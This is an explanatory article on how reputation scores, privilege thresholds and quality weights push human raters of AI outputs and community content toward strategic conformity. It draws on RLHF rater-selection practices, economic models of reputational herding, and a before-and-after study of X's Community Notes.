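# Strategic rating: how reputation scores, privileges and quality weights affect the people who rate AI outputs

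## How are human raters scored, and what depends on the score?

Strategic rating means judging content with one's own standing as a rater in mind. A rater is anyone, paid or not, who judges content or AI outputs, and a reputation score is a platform's running record of how well that person seems to rate. Strategic rating can arise wherever platforms keep such scores, including for volunteers who vote on forum posts and for many of the paid workers whose judgements go into training AI models. A good score may bring more work, better pay or more say over the outcome, so a rater who understands the system has a reason to give the answer that will score well. Often the rater also believes that answer. When they don't, the platform collects an answer that isn't the rater's honest judgement, and an AI developer may then train a model on it.

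### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model that has only learned to predict web text does not reliably do what a user asks. To make it more reliable, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model further using people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a three-step version that most later accounts resemble. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to imitate them. Next, raters ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36). The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number,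 how much people would like the answer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained version limited how much this step could exploit quirks of the reward model.

The link between a rater's choice and the reward is the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Each answer has a reward r, and

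P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A, and a difference of 2 raises that to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), so every label pushes the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's reward down. A wrong label on an easy comparison moves the rewards more than a right one does, because the push is strongest when the label contradicts the model's current prediction. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons, so it treats a considered judgement and a guess at what a reviewer wants to see the same way.

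Some newer pipelines skip the reward model and update the language model directly on the preference pairs (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Humans Help LLMs*). Developers also get much of their feedback from other models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of public documents from five large developers, found that model-generated data had come to outweigh human data in Meta's and Alibaba's accounts. But OpenAI was still hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), and Anthropic confirmed to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review.

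### Five ways of scoring a rater

Raters' preferences can't be checked against an answer key, because two careful people may prefer different answers. The quality of the finished model can't be traced back to any one rater either, because it is known too late and reflects too many other influences. Checking a rater therefore requires comparing their choices with a substitute for the truth, and platforms use several.

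Gold questions are tasks whose answer the platform already knows, mixed in with ordinary ones. For preference work, this requires first finding comparisons clear enough to have a known answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements: the answer should be close to certain, and the question should look like all the others. In experiments on Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, questions chosen this way revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual survey check, which tells people to pick a particular option. Attention tests are a cruder check of the same kind. In the data collection behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of the tasks in a training phase were attention tests, and a queue of work moved on to real collection only after raters had passed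 at least 85% of the tests in it. This threshold applied to the queue as a whole, not to individual raters.

Raters can be scored on how often they agree with other raters, which requires no answer key. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, lists this as one of two standard screens, along with agreement with experts. Judging raters by whether they match the final combined result is called consensus-based auditing. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites an earlier summarization project in which the researchers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so a conscientious rater can expect to differ from a colleague roughly one time in four. Over 50 comparisons, chance alone typically shifts an agreement rate of that size by about six percentage points, so a short trial can easily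 put a good rater on the wrong side of a cutoff.

A reviewer's mark comes from a more senior person who checks a sample of the work. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark whose raters judge video, reviewers inspected a random 20% of each batch. If more than 10% of the inspected judgements contained errors, a different rater redid the entire batch. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues say the industry relies heavily on expert checking but argue that it suits preference data badly, because an expert who disagrees with a rater may just have different tastes.

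On online labour markets such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), clients accept or reject each piece of finished work. A worker's approval rate is the share accepted, and it carries over from one client to the next. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 report on their raters, gives a 95% acceptance rate on earlier jobs as the typical screen. Because the rate combines many clients' decisions on unrelated tasks, a rejected transcription job can count against someone who wants to compare chatbot answers.

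Developers can use a long-established statistical technique to estimate each rater's reliability from patterns in the data after the labels are collected. Liu and colleagues propose a version suited to preferences. It checks whether a rater's answers are consistent with each other, which allows for unusual taste. Their model assumes that a rater judges some share of the comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random, and it estimates the careful share. A rater may never know the estimate exists, in which case it can hardly affect how they rate.

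### What the score decides

A rater's score can determine how much their judgements influence the result. Under quality weighting, some raters' judgements count for more than others', and a platform that discards a rater's labels gives them zero weight. How much this matters to raters depends on what they want. Someone who is paid by the task and never sees the result loses nothing when the platform discards a label, as long as the payment arrives, but a volunteer who wants a particular post to rise may care about little besides their influence.

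Scores also govern access to work and powers. A privilege threshold is a score or count above which a rater gains access, powers or better-paid work. Raters for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, could begin live work only after their agreement with expert labels reached a set level. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-sounding AI answers are in 47 languages, required raters to match the researchers' answers on 80% of a practice test and retrained those who fell short. There may be further selection after entry. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers picking out raters with high agreement as "super raters".

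Pay can also depend on the score. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater's estimated care passes a test. Other contracts raise pay in proportion to measured quality. In practice, influence, access and income often change together, since a rater whom the platform removes from a project loses all three on the same day.

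### What laboratories have published about choosing raters

The fullest accounts of how raters are scored date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often each candidate's labels matched those of the researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on each task and an average score of 6 out of 7 for written answers to delicate prompts. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and the final choice was subjective.

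Two details in the same paper make it harder to treat agreement as a measure of quality. A second group of raters, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did (77.3% against 72.6%). OpenAI also changed its instructions, telling raters to put helpfulness first for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. A rater whose opinions stayed the same could therefore have agreed with the researchers in one phase and disagreed with them in the other.

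Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement in its early work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) states that the researchers used no direct measure of label quality to filter workers. Reputation still affected who could take part, because they began with US workers who held MTurk's "master" status, which the marketplace grants for past performance. From the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, they then chose a "select" list based mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They reasoned that people who write well and hold interesting conversations probably judge well too. When the researchers later measured their agreement with the workers, it averaged about 63%, which they called poor. A cutoff like OpenAI's might have removed many of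 these workers, but it would not necessarily have improved the data, since Anthropic had deliberately favored diversity.

Meta's screening for Llama 2 was the most elaborate of the three. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests. The first was a timed language exam. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics and answer ranking, and candidates needed 80% agreement with Meta's criteria to pass. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers on 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, and had to match the team on more than 26. The fourth was a writing test that staff marked by hand. Chalkidis doubts that these tests applied to the people who supplied preference comparisons, rather than to those who wrote example answers. *Llama 2* mentions selecting annotators for its "different data collection tasks", and two of the tests include ranking, which suggests they did apply, but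 the paper never states this explicitly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adds only that preference collection worked much as before and that a quality analysis gave raters regular feedback.

After that, developers disclosed less. Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared raters for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that outside platforms engage and manage the workers, and list the kinds of task they do. Google's Gemini report includes a general commitment to good practice, and the documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen don't cover the subject. The detailed disclosures of 2025 and 2026, such as those for *MENLO* and *PLLuM*, come from research datasets, benchmarks and a national model project, so they don't show what the largest developers do.

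*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader audit, had similar results. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of that drop may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had tightened others. A harder test less easily explains the scores for upstream resources, a category that covers data, labour and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of 34 points there, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The index covers data workers' instructions, pay, location and protections, but not how companies score them, so even a company with full marks might not have disclosed this. For the current flagship models, then, outsiders do not know where the cutoffs lie, or whether a rater with a low score loses influence, work or money.

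### Five behaviours that are easy to confuse

A rater who knows about a score may respond in several ways, and they do very different things to the data.

| Behaviour | What the rater does | What the label then carries |
|---|---|---|
| More effort | Reads both answers closely and checks claims | The rater's own judgement, with fewer slips |
| Less effort | Clicks through, or follows a shortcut such as length | Noise, or the shortcut |
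| Strategic conformity | Reports what others are expected to say, to protect the score | A forecast of other people's opinions |
| Collusion | Coordinates ratings or answers with other raters, to raise scores or steer a result | The terms of the arrangement |
| Sabotage | Misreports on purpose to damage or bend the result | The rater's aim |

Platforms score raters to encourage the behaviour in the first row. However, a platform cannot tell from a rise in agreement alone whether raters have started to read more carefully, guess the majority view or share answers. A fall in agreement is also ambiguous, because it can come from carelessness, sabotage or honest people with minority tastes.

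Strategic rating can make a reward model score the less preferred answer higher, whereas random errors tend only to shrink the gap between answers. Suppose that 90% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that every rater flips a coin on one comparison in five. A's share falls to 82%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.5. A still leads, and more data will make the estimate of that lead more precise. Now suppose that 60% of raters honestly prefer a short answer A, but 40% of all raters choose the long answer B regardless of their own view, because they believe that reviewers like length. A now wins only 36% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher, and more data of the same kind will reinforce the error.

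Treating low-effort rating as a coin flip is convenient, but real shortcuts can also bias labels in one direction. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that workers often preferred answers containing broken web addresses. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, and nothing suggests that the workers were trying to improve a score, yet the labels were biased much as they would be under strategic conformity. A bias in the data is therefore not enough to show that raters are acting strategically. Showing that requires evidence that their behaviour changes when the score or its consequences change.

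Sabotage differs from the others in its motive. Liu and colleagues contrast their own careless rater with a rater in Hao and Duan's (2024) model who misreports to pull the combined result towards a personal interest. Such a rater may accept a worse score to gain influence, or may rate honestly for months to build up a high score before misreporting. Remedies aimed at laziness, such as a bonus for passing gold questions, do little against someone who can answer the gold questions correctly and lie on the rest.

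### Why community sites count as evidence

Laboratories keep their scores private, so much of what researchers can observe about scored raters comes from other sources, such as community sites, which have run reputation systems since the late 1990s. Their rules are public, and members' scores are often visible. The rules sometimes change on a known date, which lets researchers compare behaviour before and after.

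Votes on public websites have also served directly as preference data. Members of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, vote posts up or down. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic first trained the reward models in its 2022 work on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using community up-votes to indicate preference. Meta started training Llama 2's reward models on public data while its own raters were still working. That data included Stack Exchange posts and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which draws on Reddit. Stack Exchange lets members vote only after they have earned a little reputation, so some of the preferences in these collections came from people who had already passed a reputation threshold.

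*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instructs an AI judge on the Stanford data to pick which of two Reddit answers readers are more likely to upvote. The instructions add that people often vote for interesting or entertaining answers as well as helpful ones. A reward model fitted to the Stanford data learns to predict popularity on Reddit, including any distortion in the voting, although Meta's own collection of about 1.4 million comparisons will have diluted the effect in Llama 2.

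The comparison with paid work has limits. Community members choose what to vote on, can often see how others have voted, and earn status rather than a wage. A contractor who falls below a cutoff may lose the job. Studies of volunteers can show the direction in which a scoring rule changes behavior, but studies of paid raters are needed to show how strongly it affects people who depend on the income.

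## When does a score make honest rating costly?

Rating honestly puts a rater at a disadvantage whenever a different answer would score better. How often that happens depends on what the platform compares the rater's answers with and how much the rater can guess before reading the output.

### Matters of taste

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that a platform scores each rater on agreement with another randomly chosen rater. A rater who prefers B and knows about the split would match the other rater 80% of the time by choosing A, but only 20% of the time by choosing B. Rating honestly therefore lowers this rater's expected agreement on that comparison by 60 percentage points. With a 55–45 split, the reduction would be 10 points. The reduction is larger for raters with rarer preferences, and there is none for raters in the majority.

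Over a whole job, honest disagreement can lower a rater's score enough to get them removed. If every comparison splits raters 80 to 20, and a typical rater is in the minority on one in five, an honest rater agrees with an honest peer 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A rater who always picks the majority's favourite agrees with that peer 80% of the time. A 75% cutoff would therefore remove the honest rater and keep the other. If everyone learns to pick the majority's favourite, the recorded split goes from 80–20 to 100–0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80–20 split means a reward gap of about 1.4, but no finite gap fits a unanimous vote, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart even though one rater in five disagreed.

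This assumes that the rater can predict the majority. A new rater may have no better guide to other people's taste than their own, in which case the honest answer also scores best. But feedback on past ratings teaches raters what the majority tends to like. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, model the resulting trade-off between private belief and the expected penalty for disagreeing.

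Whether conformity does harm depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one possible role, "extension", in which raters apply the designers' preferences. It classifies InstructGPT as an example because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and screened candidates for agreement with themselves. In this role, raters who set aside their own taste to match the researchers are doing the job properly. The same behaviour does harm when raters are meant to supply evidence of what people in general want, because their ratings no longer reflect their own preferences.

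### Matters of fact

Many comparisons depend on a true-or-false question, such as whether a proof works. Suppose a rater starts out thinking A has an 80% chance of being the better answer, perhaps because it is more detailed and detailed answers are usually right. The rater then reads both answers and forms an impression that favours B. The rater's impressions are right 70% of the time.

Suppose a rater starts out 80% sure that A is better, then forms an impression that favours B, and such impressions are right 70% of the time. Either A is better and the impression is wrong (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24), or B is better and the impression is right (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). The chance that A is better is therefore 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so a rater who is scored on being right chooses A. The rater would also have chosen A if the impression had favoured A, so the label doesn't show which impression the rater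 had. If the rater had started out 60% sure, the chance that A is better would be 0.18/0.46, or about 39%, and the rater would choose B.

In general, let p be the prior (the starting belief in A) and q the accuracy of the private signal (here, the impression). A rater whose signal favors B still says A if p(1 − q) > (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p > q. So when the prior exceeds the signal's accuracy, the rating doesn't reveal the signal.

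A rater who says A in this case is giving a sincere best guess, not lying or strategically conforming, and might give the same answer with no score at all. But that answer hides the rater's own impression, which is useful when ratings are combined. If eleven raters report independent impressions that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven report their best guess, they all say A and are right 80% of the time, and a thousand more raters would not improve on that. They miss the surprising errors, where an answer looks good but has something wrong with it. Asking for a probability would preserve the information, because a rater would put A's chances at 63% after an impression against A and 90% after an impression in its favor.

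Scoring raters against each other adds another problem. With the earlier prior of 60%, a rater scored against the truth reports B. If the other raters report their impressions, B matches one of them 54% of the time, so honesty still gives the better score. But if the others say A whatever they see, B never matches. A group can settle into this habit, and no single rater can improve their score by breaking it. Kamar and Horvitz (2012) warn in *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* that workers can manipulate rewards for agreement, whether the platform compares them with a peer or with the system's final output.

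Kamar and Horvitz base their alternative on peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score a rater against other raters' reports so that honest reports earn more on average. The platform turns each report into a forecast of what someone else will say, and pays for the forecast's accuracy. With the prior of 80%, a report of B becomes a forecast that another honest rater has a 45% chance of saying B, while a report of A becomes a forecast of 34%. A rater whose impression favoured B believes the chance is 45%, so reporting B earns more on average, even though A is still the likelier answer. Kamar and Horvitz replace the single peer with the consensus the system would have reached without this rater, so that a careful rater doesn't lose money by being paired with a careless one.

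Their proof holds only if the task has a correct answer, which rules out questions of taste, and if the platform's statistical model of how workers report is accurate and known to everyone. Under those conditions, honesty is the best choice for a worker who expects the others to be honest, but a group might still settle into other ways of reporting. Their longer report, *Incentives and Truthful Reporting in Consensus-centric Crowdsourcing* (2012), also studies the rules in a noisy real-world setting where workers may lack this shared knowledge of the model.

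### Experts with a reputation to protect

Economists have studied the same problem in people who advise or invest for others and want to look capable. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. In the model, two managers decide one after the other. Neither knows whether they are smart or dumb, and the market judges them by their decisions and the results. The lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explain the key assumption that smart managers get information about the same truth, while dumb ones get unrelated noise. The market therefore takes agreement as a sign that managers are smart, and it blames each of them less when they fail together.

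*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that herding does not need this assumption. In the earlier example, with a prior of 60% and impressions that are right 70% of the time, a rater working alone reports honestly. If the rater first sees that one honest colleague chose A, the chance that A is better rises to 78%. An impression in favour of B lowers it only to 60%, so the rater still says A, and so does everyone who comes later. A profit-seeking investor might also copy others, because their choices are good evidence. But a manager guarding a reputation may copy even an investment that its owner, with the same information, would refuse.

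*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who reports a private signal to an evaluator, who later learns the truth and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. With two possible answers, the condition for honesty is the one derived above, so an expert whose signal is right 70% of the time reports it honestly only if the prior is between 30% and 70%. When signals can take any value on a scale, full honesty is almost never stable. One exception is when nobody has any prior expectation. In the paper's main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme report looks too much like noise. Ranking experts against each other does not make full honesty stable.

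*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), a companion paper, examines how much information experts still convey. In its model, an expert can convey at most the direction of a signal, not its strength, and conveys nothing if the prior is lopsided enough. When experts report in turn, learning stops after finitely many reports, before the question is settled. If raters behave like these experts, a form that asks how much better one answer is will collect little beyond which answer they prefer.

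In these models, the evaluator eventually learns the truth, but a reviewer of AI ratings often can't. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines subjective evaluation, where the supervisor's own opinion affects the mark. A firm that uses such marks to motivate its workers also gives them a reason to agree with the supervisor. Prendergast shows that the firm may do better to drop incentive pay and keep its workers honest. This model fits the reviewer's mark in AI rating more closely than the others do, and it suggests that tying pay to measured quality doesn't always help.

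The theory doesn't always predict conformity. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) points to models in which advisers lean away from the expected answer to look clever, and finds that active selection by the person receiving the advice can undo the incentive to herd. Greater transparency can also encourage conformism, according to work cited in *Anonymous Accountability* (2026). In AI rating, the direction of the bias depends on details of the scoring rule that outsiders rarely know.

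### When the honest answer looks bad

An expert may also knowingly give a wrong answer. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a car mechanic whose wish to look good destroys all the value of the service. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Bad mechanics always replace the engine, while good ones want what the customer wants. Customers can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them.

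Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the customer and a good mechanic, and the wrong one costs each of them 2. After enough engine replacements in a row, customers will conclude that the mechanic is bad and stay away. Now suppose a good mechanic is one replacement short of that point, and the next car really needs a new engine. The mechanic can replace it, earn 1 and lose all future business, or do a useless tune-up, lose 2 and prove that they aren't bad. If customers then return, the tune-up is the better choice once more than three of them follow. Customers can work this out too, so they stay away one replacement earlier. The same reasoning then applies at that earlier point, and so on, until a sufficiently patient mechanic gets almost no work.

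In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) find that the result requires that customers be free to stay away and that every action that would attract them carry some risk of looking like the work of a bad mechanic. The effect persists even if customers get imperfect information about how the repairs turned out, but it disappears when enough mechanics are known to be committed to honest work.

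A rater who flags harmful answers could face a similar choice if some careless raters flag everything. An honest rater who has just flagged several harmful answers in a row might let the next one pass to avoid looking careless. This reasoning applies better to a one-off client on a labour market, who can hire someone else, than to a developer that keeps the same raters for months. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run aims, and a long-term employer can check a suspicious run of flags before acting on it.

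### Following visible votes

People also follow one another's ratings when there is no score to protect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a randomised experiment on a social news site where members vote comments up or down. The study covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. They gave some comments an artificial up-vote, gave others an artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone for comparison. An artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial down-votes had no such lasting effect because other members corrected them.

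The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" category. In his summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports little sign that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, and concludes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher who was not involved, suggested to MIT News that a general lean towards positive votes on the site might explain why only up-votes snowballed.

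Muchnik and colleagues offered no reward for agreeing, so their experiment shows social influence rather than strategic conformity. Hiding the running total until someone has voted would remove the influence they measured, but a rater who needs a high agreement score and has learned from experience what most people choose could still conform.

### When a score improves the work

A score can also make raters try harder. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, a set of slides on tests with crowdworkers, reports that rewards and penalties for accuracy or agreement worked better than appeals to motivation. The theory suggests that a score helps most when answers can be checked, the standard doesn't depend on the other raters, and the right answer is hard to predict without reading the material.

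When answers can be checked, a careful rater who disagrees with everyone can still turn out to be right. An independent standard, such as a test suite for code, keeps raters from settling into saying A only because everyone else does. Careful reading also helps a rater's score more when the right answer is hard to predict. Suppose that careful reading produces an impression that is right 90% of the time. If A is right in 80% of cases, a rater who always says A without reading scores 80%, so careful reading adds 10 points. If A is right half the time, reading adds 40 points. If the impression is right only 70% of the time and A is right in 80% of cases, reading adds nothing, and a rater who cares only about the score may as well skip it.

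Gold questions with factual answers can meet all of these conditions, but only if the platform varies which kind of answer is right. If the longer answer is correct on four in five gold questions, a rater can score 80% by always choosing the longer one. Questions of taste fail the first condition because they have no answer key.

The effect on effort may also fade. Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), present Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which people work hard because employers are still learning how able they are. As the record grows, each result counts for less and effort falls towards zero. If one result carries as much weight as the employer's initial impression, the first result makes up half of the employer's estimate of ability, but after 99 results each counts for 1%. Effort persists if ability keeps changing, because old results go out of date.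 A platform could produce a similar incentive by scoring only recent work.

### Choosing tasks and spending a good record

A rater can raise their score, without misreporting anything, by avoiding tasks that might lower it. A typical honest rater agrees with an honest peer about 90% of the time on comparisons that split raters 95 to 5, but only about 50% of the time on comparisons that split them 55 to 45. If raters can choose their tasks and the score ignores difficulty, they can protect their scores by taking the obvious comparisons and skipping the contested ones. The platform then gets the fewest labels on the contested comparisons, where it most needs them, even though every label it receives may be honest.

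Some raters may build up a good score to exploit it later. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) noted that online sellers could do this, building a reputation quickly because a very large market lets them flourish for a while without repeat customers. In the model in *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time* (Mell, 2015), a player builds reputation when it is below a certain level and exploits it when it is above, so in the long run it hovers around that level. Raters facing a privilege threshold could similarly work carefully until better-paid tasks open up, ease off, and then recover just in time to keep them.

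How a platform learns about quality affects which raters reduce their effort. Wolitzky presents another model in which firms with a high reputation reduce their effort if the market learns mainly from conspicuous successes, because one more success would add little. If the market learns mainly from conspicuous failures, these firms keep working to avoid one, while firms with a low reputation may give up. Hidden tests that catch mistakes resemble the second case, so they may keep good raters careful but do little to motivate those who already expect to fail.

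Quality weighting gives saboteurs an extra reason to build up a high score first, because each dishonest rating then counts for more. *Anonymous Accountability* cites a related result by Pavesi and Scotti (2014) that honest advice can be harder to get from an adviser with an interest in the outcome when the adviser also cares about a reputation for ability.

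## What happened when Community Notes tied privileges to agreement?

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and they rate each other's notes. In September 2022, Twitter began requiring new volunteers to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched the final verdicts. X publishes every note and rating, so Alimohammadi and colleagues could compare ratings from before and after the change. Raters with minority views moved towards the majority, as strategic conformity would predict. But the site changed in several other ways that autumn, and the timing of the new rule fits the shift less well than it first appears.

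### How ratings decide which notes appear

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Raters mark a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. At first, 84% of a note's ratings had to be favourable. Outside researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that Twitter's researchers built to replace it. The algorithm favours notes that people with opposing views find helpful, an approach called bridging.

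The algorithm predicts the rating r that rater u gives note n as

r = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n

- μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- h_u is how lenient this rater is compared with others.
- f_u and g_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
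- i_n is the note's helpfulness, meaning the approval that the other terms can't explain.

The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. It has no separate data on what raters believe. The penalty is five times heavier on μ, h_u and i_n than on the viewpoint terms, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high i_n only if raters across the viewpoint scale like it.

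Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (h_u = 0), and nine in ten have a viewpoint of +0.8 while the rest have −0.8. One note has a helpfulness (i_n) of 0.1 and leans towards the majority (g_n = 0.5). The model predicts a rating of 0.8 from the majority and 0 from the minority, an average of 0.72. Another note has a helpfulness of 0.45 and no lean, so the model predicts 0.75 from everyone. The averages are almost the same, but X displays a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, so only the second note appears.

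In the original version, a note with an i_n of −0.08 or lower counted as Not Helpful, and a note between that and the Helpful threshold kept the label "needs more ratings". Most notes never lose that label. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 were ever published.

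### Two rewards for agreement

Twitter was already judging raters by agreement before September 2022. The algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues describe first gives each note a provisional verdict. It then calculates what share of each rater's early ratings matched the verdicts, drops everyone below 66%, and fits the model again without them. This filter is a blunt kind of quality weighting. Together with similar tests for people who had written notes, it removed roughly half of the raters and ratings in the pilot data.

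Twitter tried to stop raters from copying a known verdict by counting only the first five ratings on a note, and only those made within 48 hours. A note had no verdict until it had five ratings, and Twitter did not release the rating data until after 48 hours, but raters could still guess the verdict.

Rating Impact, a score introduced in September 2022, set a threshold for writing notes. According to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*, new contributors start at zero and can write notes once they reach five. The score rises when someone rates a note before it has a verdict and the verdict then agrees with the rating, and falls when the verdict disagrees, according to the company's explanation quoted in Social Media Today. Contributors can lose the right to write notes if at least three of their last five end up as Not Helpful.

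If each match adds one point and each mismatch subtracts one, a rater who matches 80% of verdicts gains an average of 0.6 points per decided note and needs about eight decided notes to reach five points. A rater who matches 60% needs about 25, and one who matches half makes no progress on average. Honest disagreement therefore delays or blocks access, while rating a note that never gets a verdict doesn't change the score.

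Bridging reduces this pressure somewhat. A note that passes has support from both sides, so an honest minority rater will often agree with the verdict. A rater who wants a high score also has to predict the algorithm's verdict, which can differ from the majority's opinion.

The system has become more complicated since 2022, but its basic rewards have lasted. A September 2024 copy of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* keeps the 66% cutoff and adds a heavy penalty for marking abusive notes as helpful. Mohammadi et al. (2026) describe Rating Impact as before, with five points unlocking the right to write notes. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings, according to a public comment submitted to Meta's Oversight Board (2025).

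### Before and after Rating Impact

X doesn't publish its estimates of raters' viewpoints, so Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed them. For each week from June 2022 to May 2023, they ran X's code on all the ratings up to that point. They treated 1 October 2022 as the start of the new rules.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale | 41.6% | 36.2% |
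| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, same 1,202 users | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note was published | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note was published | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Mean squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The raters who stayed on the minority side also moved closer to the middle, with their average distance from zero falling from 0.52 to 0.41. The correlation measures how closely people's ratings followed the match between their own viewpoint and the note's (f_u g_n). Because the researchers followed the same 1,202 people, newcomers' own ratings can't explain the fall. In a regression on the same ratings, the effect of a viewpoint match also fell, from 1.38 to about 0.85.

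More notes reached the public on all kinds of topics, but the increase was smaller on controversial ones. The researchers measured this gap using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. From the 12 weeks before the change to the 12 weeks after it, the publication rate rose by 8.8 percentage points more for uncontroversial topics than for controversial ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). From the same earlier period to weeks 13 to 26 after the change, the difference was 11.9 points.

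Minority raters also changed what they rated. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, but they did not give fewer ratings overall. They seem to have moved to safer topics, as one would expect of people protecting a score.

### From a private opinion to a published rating

Alimohammadi and colleagues offer a model of how a penalty for disagreement could produce these patterns. A rater has a private opinion of a note, s, and a guess about the eventual consensus, m. The rater chooses a report, a, to make the following loss as small as possible:

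(ρ/2)(a − s)² + ((1 − ρ)/2)(a − m)²

The first part is the cost of misreporting one's opinion, and the second is the expected cost of disagreeing. The weight ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ(a − s) + (1 − ρ)(a − m) = 0, and therefore

a = ρs + (1 − ρ)m

A rater whose own opinion is 0.9 and who expects a consensus of 0.3 reports 0.72 if ρ, the weight on their own opinion, is 0.7, but only 0.48 if ρ is 0.3. The researchers assume, without measuring it, that ρ is lower on controversial notes, where raters have more to fear from disagreeing.

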